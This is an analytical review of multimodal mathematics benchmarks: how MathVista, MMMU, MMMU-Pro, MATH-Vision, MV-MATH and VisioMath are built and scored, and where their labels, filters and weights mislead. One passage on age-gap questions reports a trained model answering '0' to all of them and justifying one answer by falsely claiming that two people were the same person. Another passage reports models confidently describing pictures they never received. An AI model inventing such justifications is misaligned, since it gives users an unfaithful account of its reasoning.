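GPT-4's score of 44.7% probably overstates how much geometry it could do from the text, because that is the best of three results. It scored 37.0% on the same items without worked examples and 33.2% when it wrote a program for each problem. Always choosing the most common answer would score about 34%, so lucky guesses could account for part of its score. The six-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-4V isn't a clean measure of what the diagrams add, either, because the two models received different prompts and Lu and colleagues had to enter GPT-4V's questions by hand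 in a chat window.

In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of each picture, written by Bard, along with any text extracted by character-recognition software. GPT-4's overall score rose from 29.2% to 33.2%, a gain of 40 items. It got 42 more word problems, 21 more figure questions and 9 more textbook questions right. Despite the overall gain, it got 27 fewer geometry items right, a fall of 13 points on that task, and 5 fewer items in visual question answering. Lu and colleagues attribute the method's weak results partly to poor descriptions. Bard's description of one graph, for instance, correctly mentioned a horizontal line but gave a made-up height for it.

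Some of the categories are also very small. Lu and colleagues report that two open-source models beat GPT-4V in logical reasoning, by 24.3% to 21.6%. These percentages fit a group of 37 items, so the two models each got 9 right and GPT-4V got 8.

*Label-free steering* (2026), a paper on training models with questions that have no answer labels, counts 49 age-gap questions among the 1,000 testmini items. The model it examines initially got none of them right, mostly because it replied that the gap could not be determined. After training, it answered "0" to all 49 and was right once, on a photograph where the true gap was 0. It justified that answer by falsely claiming that the two people were the same person.

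A model that declines to identify people or guess their ages cannot earn the 4.9 points that these 49 questions carry. They are also more than a quarter of the 179 items in visual question answering. If GPT-4V missed all of them, it got 68 of the other 130 right, or 52%, which is close to its overall score. One question template could then explain most of its apparent weakness in that task. Its 20.1% on numeric common sense may have the same explanation, because Lu and colleagues list that skill for all their photograph sources.

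### Is it a mathematics test?

The main argument for breadth is that people give general models all kinds of pictures, such as charts, textbook diagrams and price lists. Lu and colleagues argue that earlier datasets each covered one task or one kind of picture, and their results support mixing them. Bard trailed GPT-4V by only 3.4 points, or seven items, in geometry but by 27.9 points in word problems. A benchmark made only of geometry would have made the two models look nearly equal. *Canvas-of-Thought* (2026) still describes MathVista as one of the most authoritative benchmarks in the field.

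When Zhang and colleagues introduced MathVerse in 2024, they objected to this breadth. They argued that 19 of MathVista's 28 existing sources cover "peripheral tasks", such as photographs, plots and charts, which do not directly test mathematical skill. They therefore restricted MathVerse to plane geometry, solid geometry and functions, and left out statistics, tables and puzzles. Two of them had also worked on MathVista.

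The count of 19 out of 28 overstates the problem, because those sources supply 44.6% of the items and the annotators had removed questions that they judged not to be mathematical. Some of the 19 consist of charts, and reading charts is part of school statistics. But the filter was not strict. It kept the age-gap questions and an item that asks for the highest amount a pictured measuring cup measures, although the answer, 400, is printed on the side. Sources made for mathematics also contain easy questions, such as the candy question, which only requires adding 6 cents and 7 cents.

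The objection matters most when people treat the score as a measure of mathematical ability. *DatBench* (2026), a cleaned-up collection of 33 datasets from the data company DatologyAI, places MathVista under "Math & Logic" for its algebra and geometry. Yet in Lu and colleagues' own labels, arithmetic and statistics each apply to more items than algebra or geometry does. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) lists MathVista among expert-level benchmarks, although only 10.8% of MathVista's problems are at college level. MathVista is better described as a test of handling quantities in many kinds of pictures. Its geometry and algebra subscores are more useful to anyone interested in those subjects.

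### What a change in the overall score can mean

The overall score on testmini is a weighted average of the five task scores:

Overall = 0.269 × figures + 0.208 × geometry + 0.186 × word problems + 0.158 × textbook + 0.179 × visual questions

The weights depend on which datasets were available, how many suitable items each had, and the 400-item limit. Lu and colleagues did not base them on how often people ask each kind of question, so there is no reason to think a word problem should count slightly less than a geometry problem.

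Every model gets the same items, so a higher score means that a model answered more of them correctly, but it doesn't show where the model improved. A three-point rise is 30 items, which could come from a 14-point improvement in geometry, a 16-point improvement in word problems, or 30 correct guesses on the age-gap questions. It could also combine a large gain in one task with a loss in another, as happened when GPT-4 received the descriptions.

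The size of a lead also depends on the mix of items. GPT-4V led Bard by 15.1 points. If half the items had been geometry, and the rest had kept their proportions, GPT-4V would have scored 50.1% and Bard 39.3%, a lead of 10.8 points. Neither model would have answered any question differently. Using the same mix for every model keeps such shifts out of comparisons, but the choice of weights is still arbitrary.

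There is some evidence that a single number still captures a good deal. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MathVista MINI* is a database of 253,207 individual responses to the testmini items from 263 subjects. The lab fitted a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, which gives each test-taker one ability value θ and each item one difficulty value z. The probability of a correct answer is then

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

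A test-taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and the chance rises as ability exceeds difficulty. The lab fitted the values on 80% of the responses and used them to predict the rest. For a random pair of one correct and one incorrect response from the remaining 20%, the formula assigned the higher probability to the correct one about 85% of the time.

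So one ability value per test-taker, with no breakdown by skill, predicts fairly well which questions each will get right, but some of that predictive power comes from items that are easy or hard for everyone. The formula also can't represent a model that is good at charts and bad at geometry, so it can't show how common such models are.

### Unreliable labels for picture type

Reporting scores by category can show what an average hides, but only if the labels are right. Each MathVista item is labelled by source, task, school level, picture type and kinds of reasoning. For example, Lu and colleagues label a SciBench problem about a canister compressing a spring as textbook question answering, college level, scientific figure and scientific reasoning.

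Most labels follow from the source dataset. Every Geometry3K item, for instance, is a geometry problem with a geometry diagram. To check the reasoning labels, Lu and colleagues had experts label 1,000 items independently, and the experts chose exactly the same set of reasoning types for 94.1%. Lu and colleagues report no similar check for the 19 picture types.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, found mistakes in these labels while testing whether judge models use the pictures they receive. They needed bar charts that they could edit to change the correct answer, and found some labelled "pie chart" or "line plot". They called the picture-type label unreliable and instead detected bars directly from the pixels of 62 yes-or-no items from FigureQA, a dataset of computer-generated charts. Only 16 passed all their checks. The other 46 weren't necessarily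 mislabelled, because many failed when the bars were being detected or their names read.

Khanbayov and Kurban give no error rate, so nobody knows how many of the 6,141 labels are wrong. Chart labels are probably at the greatest risk of error, because FigureQA contains several kinds of chart and an item's source doesn't determine which kind it shows. Labels such as "geometry diagram" are likely to be more reliable, because the geometry sources contain few other kinds of image.

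Mislabelling a picture's type doesn't change a model's overall score, but it distorts the scores for each type. Suppose a model gets 80% of bar charts right and 50% of line plots, and that 10 of the 30 items labelled as line plots are really bar charts. The model gets 10 of the 20 real line plots right and 8 of the 10 mislabelled bar charts, so its reported line-plot score is 18 out of 30, or 60%. The 30-point gap between the two chart types then appears to be 20 points. Such errors tend to make a model's abilities look more even than they are.

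Lu and colleagues report that GPT-4V did better than their human participants on scatter plots, function graphs, geometry diagrams and tables, but not on most other picture types. The scatter plot result is the least secure of these because it depends on telling one kind of chart from another. Breakdowns by task are safer because the task follows from the source dataset. Researchers who want to compare chart types on MathVista would first have to check and relabel the pictures.

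## College exam questions: MMMU and MMMU-Pro

Almost every MathVista item involves numbers or logic. MMMU, released in the same year, has a much wider scope, with questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks in 30 subjects, from music to mechanical engineering. Fewer than 5% of the questions are in mathematics. AI companies soon began to quote MMMU scores when they released new models, so it matters how much of a score comes from mathematics and how much depends on the pictures. MMMU-Pro, a harder version, followed in 2024 because text-only models could answer some of the original questions.

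### How students collected the questions

Yue and colleagues started from common university majors and kept those that regularly use pictures to convey information. They left out law and linguistics, for example, because suitable questions were hard to find. More than 50 university students, some of them co-authors, gathered questions in their own subjects from textbooks, lecture materials and websites, and wrote new ones where necessary. To limit contamination, Yue and colleagues advised them to pick questions without an answer right beside them, such as exercises with solutions at the back of the book.

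The students collected about 13,000 questions. The co-authors removed duplicates, corrected the formatting and dropped the easiest questions, about 10% of the total. Of the 11,550 that remained, 94% are multiple-choice, usually with four options. There are 30 types of image, including charts, paintings, sheet music, medical scans and chemical structures.

### One subject in thirty

Mathematics has 540 questions, or 4.7% of MMMU. Of these, 505 are in the test set, 30 in the validation set and 5 in the development set. The validation set has 30 questions from each subject, so mathematics makes up only 3.3% of it. The MMMU results table gives only a validation score for many models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, so mathematics has little effect on their reported results.

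GPT-4V answered 45.0% of the mathematics questions in the test set correctly, against 22.2% for random guessing. It scored 55.7% overall, and its subject scores ranged from 27.0% in electronics to 89.3% in literature. If it had answered all 505 mathematics questions correctly, its overall score would have risen by 2.6 points.

Many open-source models of the time were close to chance in mathematics. BLIP-2, a multimodal model built on the language model FLAN-T5-XXL, scored 27.5% with the pictures, while FLAN-T5-XXL scored 30.7% without them. Always choosing the most common option would have scored 26.1%. Yue and colleagues found that all models did very badly on pictures of geometric shapes, sheet music and chemical structures, and that some were barely better than random.

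Other subjects also require mathematics. Physics, accounting, finance, electronics and the other engineering subjects, together with mathematics itself, make up about a third of the test set, though not all of their questions involve a calculation. Even if all of these questions are counted as mathematics, most of an MMMU score measures something else. The mathematics subject score is a better measure of mathematical ability, preferably on the test set, because the validation set has only 30 mathematics questions and each is worth 3.3 points.

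### Sorting 150 errors

Yue and colleagues drew 150 of GPT-4V's wrong answers at random and had expert annotators look for the root cause of each, which produced the breakdown mentioned earlier (35% perception, 29% missing knowledge and 26% reasoning). The remaining errors included misunderstood text (6%), refusals to answer (3%) and mistakes in the benchmark itself (2%). With a sample of 150, each of the three main shares could easily be off by seven or eight points, so their order is uncertain.

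The boundaries between the error categories are also partly a matter of convention. One computer science question shows a diagram of a finite automaton, a simple abstract machine that moves between states as it reads its input. GPT-4V identified the double circles in the diagram but did not interpret them as accepting states, in which the machine accepts the input. Yue and colleagues call this a "domain-specific" perceptual error, but they count such errors as missing knowledge. If all the knowledge errors were of this kind and the annotators had counted them as perceptual, the share of perceptual errors would be 64% instead of 35%.

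Some errors have more than one cause. In their printed examples, Yue and colleagues label the error on a music question as both perception and knowledge, and the errors on a chemistry question and a geography question as both perception and reasoning. The three wrong answers in mathematics have one label each, one for perception, one for misunderstood text and one for reasoning.

Only 18% of MMMU questions come with a written explanation of the answer. For the rest, the annotators had to rely on their own knowledge and on GPT-4V's reply, and a model's account of a picture can be misleading. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models questions about pictures without attaching them, and the models confidently described details of the missing pictures more than 60% of the time. The models often described a picture that would support the answer they had chosen. A false description in a reply may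 therefore result from the wrong answer rather than cause it. The replacement test in the Inter-GPS paper, which used Geometry3K, avoids this problem.

### Questions that need no picture

The MMMU results include a text-only baseline for GPT-4.

| Discipline | Test questions | Random guessing | GPT-4, no picture | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art and design | 1,163 | 24.1% | 32.9% | 65.3% |
| Business | 1,428 | 24.9% | 28.5% | 64.3% |
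| Science, including mathematics | 2,426 | 21.6% | 30.6% | 48.4% |
| Health and medicine | 1,752 | 25.3% | 41.3% | 63.5% |
| Humanities and social science | 947 | 22.8% | 53.0% | 76.3% |
| Technology and engineering | 2,784 | 24.8% | 28.4% | 41.7% |
| All | 10,500 | 23.9% | 33.8% | 55.7% |

Without the pictures, GPT-4 did best in subjects where it could rely on facts it had learned. It scored 82.1% in literature, not far below GPT-4V's 89.3%, but was close to chance in engineering.

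The overall 33.8% probably understates how many questions a model can answer from the text. When a reply to a multiple-choice question contained no valid answer, the scoring program picked an option at random, so a model that only replied that the picture was missing scored at chance on average, even if it could have answered from the text. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, later gave GPT-4o the 847 multiple-choice questions of the validation set without pictures. It got 52.3% right, even though they counted refusals as wrong.

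One biology question shows how this is possible. Its figure shows a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria, at five stages of infection with the letters A to E, and the question asks for the name of each stage. The options are:

- **A:** attachment, penetration, biosynthesis, maturation, lysis
- **B:** penetration, attachment, biosynthesis, maturation, lysis
- **C:** biosynthesis, penetration, attachment, maturation, lysis
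- **D:** attachment, maturation, biosynthesis, penetration, lysis

A virus must attach to a cell before it can enter, and it must make its parts (biosynthesis) before it can assemble them (maturation). Only option A lists the stages in a possible order. Llama-3-70B, a text-only model from Meta, replied that it did not see the image but that A was likely to be correct, which it was.

Yuan and colleagues give two reasons why models can answer such questions, and both apply here. The wording or the options may make only one answer plausible, or the model may already know the fact in question. A careful student would still want to see the figure, because the text doesn't establish that the figure's letters follow the order of infection.

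### How MMMU-Pro differs

In *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the group changed MMMU in three steps.

1. **Text-only filter.** Four open text-only models (Llama-3-70B, Qwen2-72B, Yi-1.5-34B and Mixtral-8×22B) answered every question ten times without the picture. They had to give an answer even if they said that they needed to see it. A model counted as able to answer a question if it was right more than five times. If at least three of the four could answer it, the question was out. From the rest, Yue and colleagues drew 1,800 at random, 60 per subject.
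2. **More options.** GPT-4o wrote additional wrong options, usually bringing the total from four to ten. Claude 3.5 weeded out the unsuitable ones, and people reviewed the results twice. The reviewers also removed 70 questions that had no clear connection to their pictures, which left 1,730.
3. **Vision-only setting.** Annotators displayed each question on a screen, with varying backgrounds, fonts and text sizes, and took a screenshot or a photograph. The model gets this one image and no text, much as when a user sends a photo of a homework sheet.

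The filter is fairly lenient. A question stays in even if, without the picture, two of the four models always get it right and the other two are right five times out of ten, which makes 30 correct answers in 40 attempts. A stricter rule would have left fewer questions, but it could not have removed every question answerable from text, because the filter depends on what these four models could answer.

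The share of mathematics is no larger than before. With at most 60 questions out of 1,730, it makes up about 3.5% of MMMU-Pro.

### From 69.1% to 49.7%

Yue and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the questions at each stage.

| Version | Questions | Random guessing | GPT-4o | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU validation set | 900 | 22.1% | 69.1% | – |
| After filtering, original options | 1,730 | 24.9% | 64.7% | −4.4 |
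| With up to ten options | 1,730 | 12.8% | 54.0% | −10.7 |
| Vision-only, up to ten options | 1,730 | 12.4% | 49.7% | −4.3 |

The official MMMU-Pro score is the average of the last two rows, which is 51.9% for GPT-4o. A paper that quotes only the ten-option result would report 54.0%.

The 4.4-point fall does not measure the effect of the filter alone, because the two scores are for different sets of questions. Only 577 of the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions come from the validation set. The validation set also includes 53 free-form questions, while MMMU-Pro is entirely multiple-choice. According to the original MMMU results table, the 69.1% came from OpenAI, so the prompt may also have been different.

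The score can also fall only slightly when the filter removes many questions. If the filter removed a fifth of them, and GPT-4o had got 90% of those right, its score on the rest would be (69.1 − 0.2 × 90) / 0.8 = 63.9%, close to its actual score after filtering. The fall would be small because GPT-4o also did well on the questions that text-only models could not answer.

**More options.** The questions are the same before and after this step, so the 10.7-point fall is a cleaner measure of its effect. Fewer lucky guesses explain about half of the fall. A model that knew 53% of the answers and guessed blindly at the rest would score 64.7% with the original options and 59.0% with the longer lists. The other five points must have other causes. Longer lists make it harder to eliminate wrong options, and some of the new options are deliberately close to the right answer. Yue and colleagues also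 observed that models often choose the option nearest to their result without settling on a definite answer, which fails more often when more options are nearby.

They illustrate the effect with an engineering problem. A solid copper bar is 1.25 m long and has a shear modulus of 45 GPa, a measure of how strongly it resists twisting. It must carry a torque of 250 N·m. The stress may not exceed 30 MPa, and one end may not twist by more than 2.5° relative to the other. The task is to find the smallest diameter, d, that meets these limits.

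- The limit on stress requires d³ = 16T / (πτ), where T is the torque and τ the maximum stress. This gives 34.9 mm.
- The limit on twisting requires d⁴ = 32TL / (πGθ), where L is the length, G the shear modulus and θ the maximum angle in radians. This gives 35.7 mm.

The bar must satisfy both limits, so the answer is 35.7 mm. With the three original options (35.7, 45.7 and 55.7 mm), GPT-4o chose 35.7 mm, but Yue and colleagues judged its working wrong and its answer lucky. With nine options, it calculated 55.68 mm and chose 55.7 mm. The example shows that a model can choose the right answer from a short list despite faulty reasoning, but not that the longer list caused the second error. GPT-4o could have made the same mistake on another attempt with the original list, which also included 55.7 mm.

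In the vision-only setting, where GPT-4o had to read the question from an image, it lost another 4.3 points. Misread text doesn't seem to be the main reason. When Yue and colleagues asked GPT-4o to copy out the questions and options, its copies were 92.3% similar to the originals, measured by the number of single-character corrections needed. Telling it to write out the question before solving it made almost no difference (49.7% against 49.4%).

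In one accounting item, GPT-4o had to complete a company's equity statement. The company began with $63,180, lost $12,000 and paid out $51,180, so its ending balance was $0. GPT-4o answered correctly when the question was given as text. When it was given as a photo, GPT-4o copied the three figures correctly but treated the company's investments as a second unknown and chose $40,000. Yue and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's replies in the vision-only setting were shorter, and that they used more words to describe the question and fewer to analyse it.

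Other models lost far more in the vision-only setting. LLaVA-OneVision-72B, an open-source model, fell from 38.0% to 24.0%, although it copied text almost as accurately as GPT-4o mini, which lost only 4.7 points. VILA-1.5-40B fell from 35.9% to 14.1%, close to chance. For models like these, the vision-only score reflects how they handle a question inside an image more than whether they know the subject.

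Yue and colleagues also sorted 60 of GPT-4o's errors in the vision-only setting and attributed 46% to reasoning, compared with 26% in the earlier analysis of GPT-4V. They take this as a sign that MMMU-Pro demands more complex reasoning. But GPT-4o is also a newer model, and if it made fewer perception errors, reasoning errors would make up a larger share of its errors even on the same questions.

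### The 2024 filter against the models of 2026

Scores on MMMU-Pro have since risen far above GPT-4o's. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), a survey that also covers the leading American models, lists 84.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. How well such a score measures visual ability depends partly on whether the filter still works for newer models.

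The results of Asadi and colleagues suggest that much of its effect has worn off. They gave three models the 1,730 MMMU-Pro questions without the pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 858 right (49.6%), GPT-5.1 829 (47.9%) and Gemini 3 Pro 772 (44.6%). The chance level is unclear because Asadi and colleagues describe the questions as having four options, whereas the standard version has up to ten. Chance would be about 25% with four options and 13% in the standard version, and all three models scored far above both.

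Newer models have more knowledge than the four used to filter the questions. Brown and colleagues compared three sizes of LLaVA-OneVision and found that its MMMU score without pictures rose with the size of its language model. Moving to a larger language model raised the score more than adding the pictures did.

They also tested whether models could be picking up on patterns in the questions, such as a tendency for the longest option to be right. They trained a small text-only model on four-fifths of the multiple-choice validation questions and their answers, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every question. This training raised the model's score by 17.9 points on a benchmark of spatial questions written from templates, but lowered it by 0.7 points on MMMU. The MMMU score rose by 5.4 points when measured by plain accuracy instead, so there may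 be some patterns to learn. But most of GPT-4o's 52.3% without pictures probably comes from general knowledge. Better-designed options would do little about that, and any filter based on what models know will weaken as they learn more.

The copper bar question shows another way to pass the filter. Its text gives the length, the shear modulus, the torque and both limits, so a model that can do the calculation doesn't need the picture. It is in MMMU-Pro because the text-only models of 2024 mostly got it wrong. As models get better at calculation, they will solve more such questions from the text alone, which probably affects mathematics and engineering more than most subjects.

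Checking what each question's text contains could catch these cases. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of whether models decline questions they cannot answer, had a language model sort MMMU questions by how much they depend on the picture. The picture is "decorative" if the text is enough to answer the question, "partial" if it helps but is not necessary, "essential" if it contains critical information the text lacks, and "exclusive" if the question is entirely about the picture. The study used only ten science and engineering subjects, because those had the highest proportion of questions in the last two groups.

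By these definitions, the copper bar's picture is decorative. The bacteriophage figure is essential or exclusive, because the text doesn't say which letter belongs to which stage, yet Llama-3 answered that question correctly without it. Sorting questions by content would therefore catch the copper bar question but miss the bacteriophage one. The MMMU-Pro filter did the reverse, so a benchmark meant to require vision needs both checks.

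Asadi and colleagues removed every question that at least one of their three models had answered correctly without the picture, which left 428 of the 1,730. They then scored the models on those 428 with the pictures. They propose repeating this filter for whichever models a researcher wants to compare.

| Model | All 1,730 questions | Remaining 428 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 72.8% |
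| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 68.2% |

The procedure also removes questions that models guessed correctly by luck, so its result does not mean that three-quarters of MMMU-Pro is answerable without pictures. Three models guessing at random, once each, would together remove about 58% of the questions if each had four options and 34% if each had up to ten. The new ranking is also unreliable, because Gemini 2.5 Pro moved ahead of GPT-5.1 by 1.1 points, or about five questions.

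More importantly, with the pictures the models got 67% to 73% right on questions that all three had failed without them. They would do far worse by guessing, so most of their correct answers on these questions must depend on the picture. The 2024 filter no longer keeps out questions that current models can answer from text, but MMMU-Pro still contains several hundred that they cannot.

Even on questions where the picture matters, a model may need only a description of it. *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?* (2026) replaced the pictures in MMMU, MMMU-Pro and MathVista with captions written by one Alibaba model, Qwen-VL-Max, and gave the captioned questions to another, Qwen3-VL-32B. Its performance dropped by less than 6.35% on each benchmark. In 2023, captions had raised the MMMU test score of FLAN-T5-XXL only from 31.2% to 31.9%, and Yue and colleagues concluded that the questions require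 a joint understanding of text and image. The newer result suggests that the captions, or the model reading them, were not good enough at the time. Most of what these questions require from a picture can be put into words, and a filter that only tests models without the pictures cannot detect this.

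## Competition problems, several pictures and pictures as answers: MATH-Vision, MV-MATH and VisioMath

Captions can replace most MMMU pictures, but a folded sheet of paper or four nearly identical graphs are harder to describe in words. Three later benchmarks contain many more problems with pictures like these. MATH-Vision (2024) takes its problems from mathematics competitions, MV-MATH (2025) has several pictures in every question, and VisioMath (2025) uses pictures as the answer options.

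### MATH-Vision: problems from real competitions

In early 2024 the best model scored 57.6% on MathVista, close to the human average of 60.3%. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning with MATH-Vision Dataset*, doubted that models were this close to people in visual mathematics. Many MathVista questions follow a few fixed patterns. All 400 items from CLEVR-Math, for instance, tell the model to subtract certain objects from a scene and ask how many are left.

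Wang and colleagues therefore took both questions and pictures from 19 competitions for school pupils. They left out the International Mathematical Olympiad because it is too hard and rarely uses pictures. About half of the 3,040 problems come from Math Kangaroo, an international contest for all school grades. A quarter come from the American AMC and AIME contests, and most of the rest are British. The group collected about 9,000 questions, about 3,500 of them with pictures. Ten science students then checked that the texts and pictures matched and removed duplicates.

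Each problem has one of 16 subject labels and one of five difficulty levels. The levels mostly follow the school grade that a contest recommends, so they are only a rough guide to difficulty. According to *Evaluating Large Vision-and-Language Models on Children's Mathematical Olympiads* (2024), Math Kangaroo awards 3, 4 or 5 points for a question, depending on how hard it is for that grade. The hardest question in a paper for younger children can therefore have a lower level than an easier question in a paper for older children.

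Wang and colleagues show three elementary-school questions answered wrongly by the three models then leading on MathVista: Gemini 1.5 Pro (63.9%), GPT-4o (63.8%) and the open-source InternVL-Chat-V1.2-Plus (59.9%).

| Question | Correct answer | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many bricks are missing from a wall? | 6 | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| In which order does a pencil pass three shapes as it moves along a line? | Triangle, square, circle | Triangle, circle, square | Square, circle, triangle | Triangle, circle, square |
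| Which letter will no grey square cover when the page is folded? | E | C | A | B |

These questions need no theorem and almost no arithmetic. The solver has to work with the picture, for example by filling a gap, following a line or folding a page. Labelled triangles like those in Geometry3K don't test this, because the solver can read off the labels and work with equations alone.

### What the MATH-Vision scores showed

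GPT-4V scored 22.8% on the full set and Gemini Pro 17.7%. A few months later GPT-4o reached 30.4%. A hundred people with at least a high-school education averaged 68.8%.

Wang and colleagues give a chance level of 5.9%, which looks too low. Half of the questions have five options, so random guessing should score about 10% overall (0.504 × 20%). By that standard, neither the open-source LLaVA-v1.5-7B (8.5%) nor GPT-4 without the pictures (8.2%) did better than guessing.

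GPT-4's score rose only to 13.1% when it also received GPT-4V's descriptions of the pictures, while GPT-4V scored 22.8% from the pictures themselves. The descriptions evidently lost some of the information these questions require, though better descriptions might lose less.

InternVL scored 10 points higher than GPT-4V on MathVista but 5.8 points lower on MATH-Vision. Wang and colleagues suggest that InternVL's developers had trained it on data closely related to MathVista, whereas MATH-Vision has no training set. Their explanation is plausible, although the two benchmarks also test different skills.

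On the official *MATH-Vision* (2024) leaderboard, the best models of 2025 have passed the human average, with Gemini 2.5 Pro scoring 73.3% and GPT-5 scoring 72.0%. The leaderboard doesn't break these two scores down by subject. The highest-scoring model with a subject breakdown is Step R1-V-Mini, a 2025 reasoning model from the Chinese company StepFun.

| Subject | People | GPT-4o (2024) | Step R1-V-Mini (2025) |
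|---|---|---|---|
| Angles | 33.5% | 17.3% | 66.5% |
| Areas | 47.2% | 29.8% | 65.8% |
| Algebra | 55.1% | 42.0% | 58.0% |
| Transformations (folding, turning, reflecting) | 69.0% | 17.9% | 46.4% |
| Combinatorial geometry | 98.4% | 28.9% | 43.2% |
| Counting | 98.5% | 22.4% | 28.4% |
| Topology | 99.8% | 34.8% | 30.4% |
| All 16 subjects | 68.8% | 30.4% | 56.6% |

Step R1-V-Mini scored twice as high as people on angle questions, presumably because many people had forgotten how to calculate angles. It answered fewer than a third of the counting and topology questions correctly, while people almost never missed them. These weaknesses barely affect the overall score because the two subjects have so few questions. The published percentages are consistent with 67 counting questions and 23 topology questions, which together make up 3% of the set. A model could miss all 90 and still score above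 90% overall. Papers that report only the 304-question subset, such as *H-OPD* (2026), provide even less evidence about these subjects.

As in MMMU, Wang and colleagues preferred questions whose answers were not printed beside them. They also assumed that companies had not trained their models on leaked contest problems, but called this only their "best estimation". The contest papers are public, so the assumption is weaker for newer models.

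### MV-MATH: several pictures in one question

MATH-Vision has 3,472 pictures for its 3,040 questions, so most questions have just one. School exercises often have more. *MV-MATH*, by a different group (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), contains 2,009 school problems with at least two pictures each. About half have exactly two, and some have as many as eight.

The group used software to extract the text and pictures from more than 300,000 problems in PDF files, which gave 49,538 problems with several pictures. Checks for missing pictures, incomplete text and errors of meaning reduced these to about 19,000. People then discarded every problem with a poor picture, such as a blurry one or one that contained text, leaving 4% of the 49,538. The remaining problems are therefore cleaner than those a student would photograph and send to a chatbot.

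The main innovation is a label for whether a question's pictures depend on one another, which they do in 1,412 questions and do not in 597. For example, if one picture shows a rectangular sheet with its measurements and a second shows the sheet after folding, the solver needs both to find the length of the crease. If a question shows four shapes and asks which is symmetrical, the solver can judge each shape separately. Three models voted on the label for each question, and two people checked the result.

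Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest with 33.9%, followed by GPT-4o with 32.1%. Fifty high-school students averaged 76.5% on a sample of 200 questions. A text-only DeepSeek model scored 16.1% without the pictures and 16.9% with descriptions of them. If the multiple-choice questions have four options, as is usual in Chinese schools, random guessing would score about 14%.

Most models did worse when the pictures depended on one another. The gap was largest for Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 7.8 points, and only two small models were exceptions. These questions require combining information from different pictures, which a single diagram cannot test. But the two groups contain different questions, so some of the gap may come from their subjects or difficulty. A cleaner test would compare two versions of the same question, one with all the facts in one picture and one with the same facts split between two.

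The difficulty labels can't settle the matter, because Wang and colleagues first assigned them by the length of each question and its written solution, and people checked them afterwards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35.7% on the "easy" questions and 37.5% on the "medium" ones, so length is at best a loose measure of difficulty for a model.

MV-MATH also has 100 multi-step questions. GPT-4o got 32.6% of the individual steps right but completed only 6% of the questions. If each step independently had a 32.6% chance of success, a model would complete about 11% of two-step questions and 3.5% of three-step questions. Accumulating errors can therefore explain the 6% without any special weakness in linking steps.

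Wang and colleagues examined 100 of Claude's errors and attributed 42% to misperception, compared with 31.9% of GPT-4V's errors in the MATH-Vision analysis. They take the difference as a sign that several pictures are harder to perceive than one. The evidence is weak because the two analyses looked at different models and the sample is small.

### VisioMath: choosing between similar diagrams

Some questions have pictures as answer options, such as one that describes a function and asks which of four graphs shows it. MV-MATH has nearly 600 of these, but many put all the options into one composite image. *VisioMath* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,800 questions in which every option is a separate picture. The questions come from Chinese high-school and college entrance exams held between 2002 and 2023. Li and colleagues cropped each option from the exam paper, transcribed the text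 and removed duplicates and flawed questions. About half of the questions also have a picture in the question itself, so a model may receive five pictures and have to work out that the last four are options A to D.

To measure how alike the options are, Li and colleagues used a model that turns each picture into a list of numbers, known as an embedding. They compared embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and lower for lists that differ. Four options make six pairs, and the similarity of a question is the lowest of the six values:

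Sim(Q) = min cos(f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)), over all pairs of different options i and j

Here f(x) is the embedding of picture x. If the six values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.97, 0.95, 0.94 and 0.91, the question scores 0.91, so even its two least similar options look much alike. A question gets a low score if one wrong option closely resembles the right one and the other two are obviously different, even though it requires a fine distinction. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with the mean and the median of the six values, and again found that models scored lowest on the questions with the most similar options.

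| | All questions | No picture in the question | Picture in the question | Least similar quarter | Most similar quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.3% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 95.7% | 89.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.9% | 86.2% | 75.2% | 86.2% | 76.9% |
| Seed1.6-Thinking | 72.3% | 85.7% | 58.0% | 82.4% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.6% | 61.6% | 42.8% | 65.8% | 45.1% |

Guessing among four diagrams earns about 25%. When the options look similar, accuracy falls by 20.7 points for GPT-4.1 and 9.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. People lose 6.7 points, so part of the models' loss probably comes from harder questions, and the rest from difficulty telling the diagrams apart. Text options don't test this ability, because a model can work out the answer from the question's diagram and look for it in the list. When the options are diagrams, it has to read each one precisely enough to reject the other three.

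A picture in the question made a larger difference for some models. Seed1.6-Thinking, from ByteDance, lost 27.7 points, while people lost 2.6. GLM-4.5V, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, fell from 69.1% to 37.2%. Li and colleagues sorted 50 of its errors and found that in 36% it had matched pictures with the wrong options. In one example, it mistook the picture in the question for option A. The other errors were misperception (34%), faulty reasoning (20%) and missing knowledge (10%).

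### Matching pictures to letters

Li and colleagues tested the matching directly. They kept the pictures in the same order but told the models that the last four belonged to options B, C, D and A, and changed the reference answers accordingly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 80.9% to 72.2%. They conclude that models rely on a picture's position instead of what the text says about it. But the instruction is unusual, and it adds a step where people might also make mistakes.

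In another test, Li and colleagues printed each option's letter under its picture. This raised the score of QwenVL-plus, an Alibaba model, from 32.9% to 42.7%, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only 0.9 points. Weaker models therefore lose many points on VisioMath because they fail to match the pictures to their letters. Gemini mostly matches them correctly when the pictures come in the normal order, so its remaining errors must largely be mistakes in reading the diagrams or in the mathematics.

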